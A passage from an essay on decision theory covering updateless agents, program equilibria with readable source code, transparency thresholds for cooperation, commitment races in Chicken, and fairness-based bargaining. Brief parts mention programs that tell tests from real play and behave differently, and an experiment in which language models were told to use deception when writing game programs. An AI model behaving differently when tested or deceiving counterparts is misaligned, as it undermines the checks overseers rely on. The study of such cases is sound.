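Soto accepts the correction and restates the problem. The agent must decide in advance which of her acts will depend on which facts. If she lets an act depend on more facts, she can respond better to what happens, but other people may exploit the dependence. No rule for balancing the two is right for every set of initial beliefs. She can't look at everything first and then choose which facts to use, because that choice would depend on what she had seen.

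One participant in the discussion suggests a compromise in which an agent updates on what she calculates but not on what she observes. She would pay if the predictor had tossed a coin, but refuse if he had used a digit she had calculated. She would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that the line between calculation and observation is sharp, and points out that other agents may still try to profit by ignoring what they could calculate.

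The compromise is attractive, but it gives up part of the claim that a good procedure makes precommitment unnecessary. Its proposer accepts that the agent will do badly when predictors use digits of pi, and suggests that the agent use a precommitment mechanism in those cases. The agent would then be like an EDT agent who wants to bind herself before she sees what is in the transparent boxes.

### Being believed

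An updateless hitchhiker gets a lift because the driver can tell from her character that she will pay. If he couldn't, he would have no more reason to pick her up than to pick up anyone else, however sincerely she meant to pay.

Games between computer programs show how much it matters whether players can read each other's decision procedures. Suppose two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

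The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If only one player does, that program defects and the other player gets at most 0. But *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that this arrangement is brittle because both players must submit exactly the same program.

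In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a sturdier program called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Nobody can exploit it, because the proof system proves only true statements.

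Two copies of DupocBot will cooperate with each other if they search far enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Their code implies that if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, they will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length implies that both copies will find the proof they need.

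Similar programs can support much more than mutual cooperation. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), players can use them to sustain any feasible outcome that is individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least as much as she could secure alone. They can do this in a single play, whereas people usually need repeated dealings.

None of this works if the players can't detect changes in each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can each replace a program with one that looks the same to the opponent but does something else. They prove that, leaving aside randomised strategies, these players can reach only the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program beforehand doesn't solve the problem if the program can distinguish the tests from the real game and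 behave differently in each.

Partial transparency may be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight programs imperfect signals about one another and measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the signal removed. In one set of trials, each program cooperated only if it was at least 80% confident that it faced an opponent it would cooperate with if it had full information. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. When programs cooperated only if they were certain, cooperation required full transparency. The exact figures depend on the eight programs, but the hitchhiker's problem also has a threshold, just above 50% accuracy.

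Agents who can't tell one another apart face a further problem. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, imagines a population of mostly updateless agents with a few CDT agents among them. Chance pairs them for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody knows who is who. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of CDT agents. With the payoffs above, the updateless agents do best as a group by cooperating if $\epsilon$ is below $2/3$. Each then expects

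$$2(1-\epsilon) - \epsilon = 2 - 3\epsilon,$$

while a CDT agent, who defects, expects $3(1-\epsilon) = 3 - 3\epsilon$. The CDT agent always comes out 1 ahead, so it has no wish to become updateless.

One reply to Dai is that an agent always benefits when others wrongly think it is like them, just as it benefits from being able to cheat unnoticed. This explains the CDT agents' advantage but doesn't remove it. The updateless agents would gain from a badge that only they could wear, because they could then cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. They would use the badge as evidence of what they will do, and don't need it to restrain themselves.

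### Is submitting a program already a commitment?

The blogger who compared Newcomb's chooser to a central bank objects that program equilibrium assumes the power to commit, since a player can't change her program after submitting it. If she could rewrite it after the other player had read it, she would have the central bank's problem again. Duclaux and colleagues also describe the programs as commitment devices, and their theorem supports the objection, because a secret rewrite is a change that the opponent can't detect.

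The objection is correct about a person who sends a program to play for her. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes program games this way, from the standpoint of principals who design policies. The objection is less convincing about an agent that is itself a program. Such an agent has submitted nothing, and it decides by running its code, so it never makes a later choice about whether to obey that code.

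Whoever reads an agent's code must also know that the agent will run it. An updateless agent may have no desire to swap its code after showing it, but a CDT agent could show the same code and then swap it. So the updateless agent may still have to pay for a seal or a guarantor, much as McClennen's Column would if Row couldn't see her character.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and another game against each other. Each program bound its player for ten rounds, a middle case between fixed and freely changeable code. The models could then inspect the opponent's previous program and write a new one. Models instructed to use deception didn't substantially outscore their opponents. Because the players met repeatedly and could punish bad behaviour later, the result doesn't isolate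 the effect of readable code.

They also gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated game and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden.

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's game, players get 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player cooperates exactly when she reads your program as cooperative, and she is right with probability $q$, then your expected payoff in a single round is $3q$ for cooperating and $5(1-q) + q = 5 - 4q$ for defecting. You should cooperate if $q$ is above $5/7$, or about 71%. The best model's accuracy was well above that, although a defector's code might be harder to read than strategies from a public library, because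 the defector would be trying to mislead.

### Commitment races

Being readable can also be dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that a driver loses 1 by swerving, nothing by going straight if the other swerves, and 10 if they crash. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver then does best to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

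Daniel Kokotajlo calls this sort of contest a *commitment race*. Each side gains by fixing its demand before it learns about the other's. A driver can lose even before the other has committed, if she works out that the other will go straight and responds by swerving. So both drivers have a reason to commit before thinking very hard, when they are most likely to commit to something foolish.

An updateless driver can't lose in this way. If she plans to go straight whatever she learns, she will do so even after seeing the other driver's wheel land on the road. But suppose she initially believes that the other driver will swerve with probability $h$, whatever she plans. Going straight is worth $-10(1-h)$ and swerving is worth $-1$, so she prefers to go straight if $h$ is above 0.9. If the other driver is also updateless and equally optimistic, each follows the plan that looked best from her own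 prior and they crash, even though neither has thrown out her steering wheel.

Two updateless agents would avoid the crash if they knew they were running the same procedure from the same prior. Like the psychological twins, they would see that both going straight costs each of them 10, and they could let a shared coin flip decide who swerves. The race is therefore a problem for updateless agents who differ. Soto sees no good reason to expect even very intelligent agents to converge on beliefs that let them coordinate.

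Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only to agents who reward commitments foolishly. Suppose he and another person must divide \$10 or get nothing, and she insists on \$6. He considers \$5 fair, so he would accept with a probability slightly below $5/6$. She then expects slightly less than $6 \times 5/6 = 5$ dollars, so she gains nothing by insisting on more than \$5, however early she committed to it.

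This policy also works when people honestly disagree about what is fair. If the other person sincerely thought \$5.50 was her fair share, he would turn her down only about one time in eleven. Kokotajlo fears a much worse result, in which agents with slightly different ideas of fairness have each resolved to punish unfair demands severely and end up at war.

Yudkowsky's answer is good for dividing money, but he admits he can't derive it from first principles. Dai doesn't know how to turn it into a general decision theory, and he includes commitment races in his 2023 list of unsolved problems. The policy also requires an agent to sometimes turn down \$4 and take nothing. An updateless agent can do that unaided, but her willingness to refuse deters only people who can recognize it.

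Another suggestion is for a driver in a game of Chicken to wear a blindfold. She can't see whether the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel, so throwing it out won't make her swerve. Kokotajlo replies that a driver who refuses to look has committed herself to acting on her prior, and two blindfolded drivers will still crash if each expects the other to swerve.

Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Dai, gives a reason to think that no decision theory can win every such contest. In a game of Chicken against a rock that always goes straight, a player following any sensible theory swerves. When two followers of the best possible theory play each other, they must be treated alike if the theory gives a unique outcome, for example by tossing a shared coin to decide who swerves. With the payoffs above, each then loses 0.5 on average, while the rock loses nothing against the same opponent.

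A follower of this theory would therefore gain 0.5 by turning herself into a rock, if her opponent treated her like any other rock. Her opponent might instead plan to swerve for natural rocks and crash into people who had made themselves into rocks to exploit him. He would have to be able to tell the two apart, and she would have to know that he could. Kosoy concludes that no prior is best in every situation. Dai would find it unsatisfying if the choice of a prior were arbitrary.

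### When the best plan is out of reach

The agents so far have been able to find the plan that is best by their own beliefs, but real agents often can't. Someone with two possible acts and thirty possible observations has $2^{30}$ plans to compare, more than a billion, and must estimate how other people would respond to each.

Dai acknowledges a more basic difficulty in his list. Updateless decision theory assumes that an agent has its own source code and its inputs as strings of symbols, so that it can treat what else depends on its output as a mathematical problem. Humans don't have their code or their inputs in this form. Dai writes that most of the problems on the list are wide open, and that he isn't sure the updateless approach is even on the right track. Kosoy objects that related research has made considerable progress and supports the intuition behind the approach, but she agrees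 that the problems remain open.

A simple device can spare an agent much of this work. If a hitchhiker leaves a \$2,000 watch with the driver until she has paid him \$1,000, she doesn't need to know how well he reads faces, or whether his forecast depends on her procedure or merely correlates with it. She only needs to see that she will want the watch back, and the driver doesn't need to understand how she makes decisions.

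Simplicity can also help an agent whose behaviour others try to predict. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with every opponent except one particular program. It cooperates with DupocBot only because its search for a proof that DupocBot is the exception fails. To establish this, DupocBot would need a short proof that a search as long as its own fails. Whether such a proof exists depends on an open problem in logic. If it doesn't exist, DupocBot defects and the other program gets −1. A program that always cooperates would get 2 from DupocBot, because its behaviour is easy to prove, so the other program would gain 3 in that match by giving up its exception.

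An agent with limited foresight may use a simple device to bind herself to the wrong thing. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad he had been unable to make the resolution binding. An agent who follows her prior without binding herself runs a similar risk, because her best plan can cover only the possibilities she has thought of.

*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a remedy and illustrates it with the game of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who moves first and predicts her perfectly. She assumes that he will swerve if he foresees that she would go straight whatever he does, so she plans to go straight. But he goes straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that he may be a reckless driver who goes straight whatever she does. If she keeps to her plan, she will crash.

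The proposal is that she ask what probability $p$ she should have given to reckless drivers at the start, had she thought of them. From that revised prior, a plan to go straight is worth $-10p$. A plan to swerve when he goes straight is worth $-1$, because an ordinary driver would foresee the plan and go straight, just as a reckless one would. So she should swerve if $p$ is above $1/10$. She has only added a possibility she had overlooked, and she is still updateless in one respect, since she doesn't treat his move as evidence about which kind of driver he is.

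An ordinary driver can take advantage of this. If he foresees that going straight will make her think of reckless drivers, he will go straight, and she will lose 1 instead of nothing. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the plan that is best by her revised prior, and it recommends following the plan.

Kokotajlo objects that the race then starts again, because people will commit to strange behaviour in order to change what others take into account. A defender of the proposal answers that if Alice had known about reckless drivers all along, she would have chosen to swerve and accepted the same loss. This answer justifies Alice's choice to swerve, but the other driver still has a reason to behave recklessly.

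A more cautious commitment would fix a procedure and leave the demand open. Before they meet, two agents who expect to bargain could each commit to a method for agreeing on the facts and a rule for dividing the gains. They would get some of the benefit of committing early and could still use what they learned later. But their rules would have to be compatible, so Kokotajlo wants such commitments to be flexible enough to accommodate reasonable agents who have adopted different rules.
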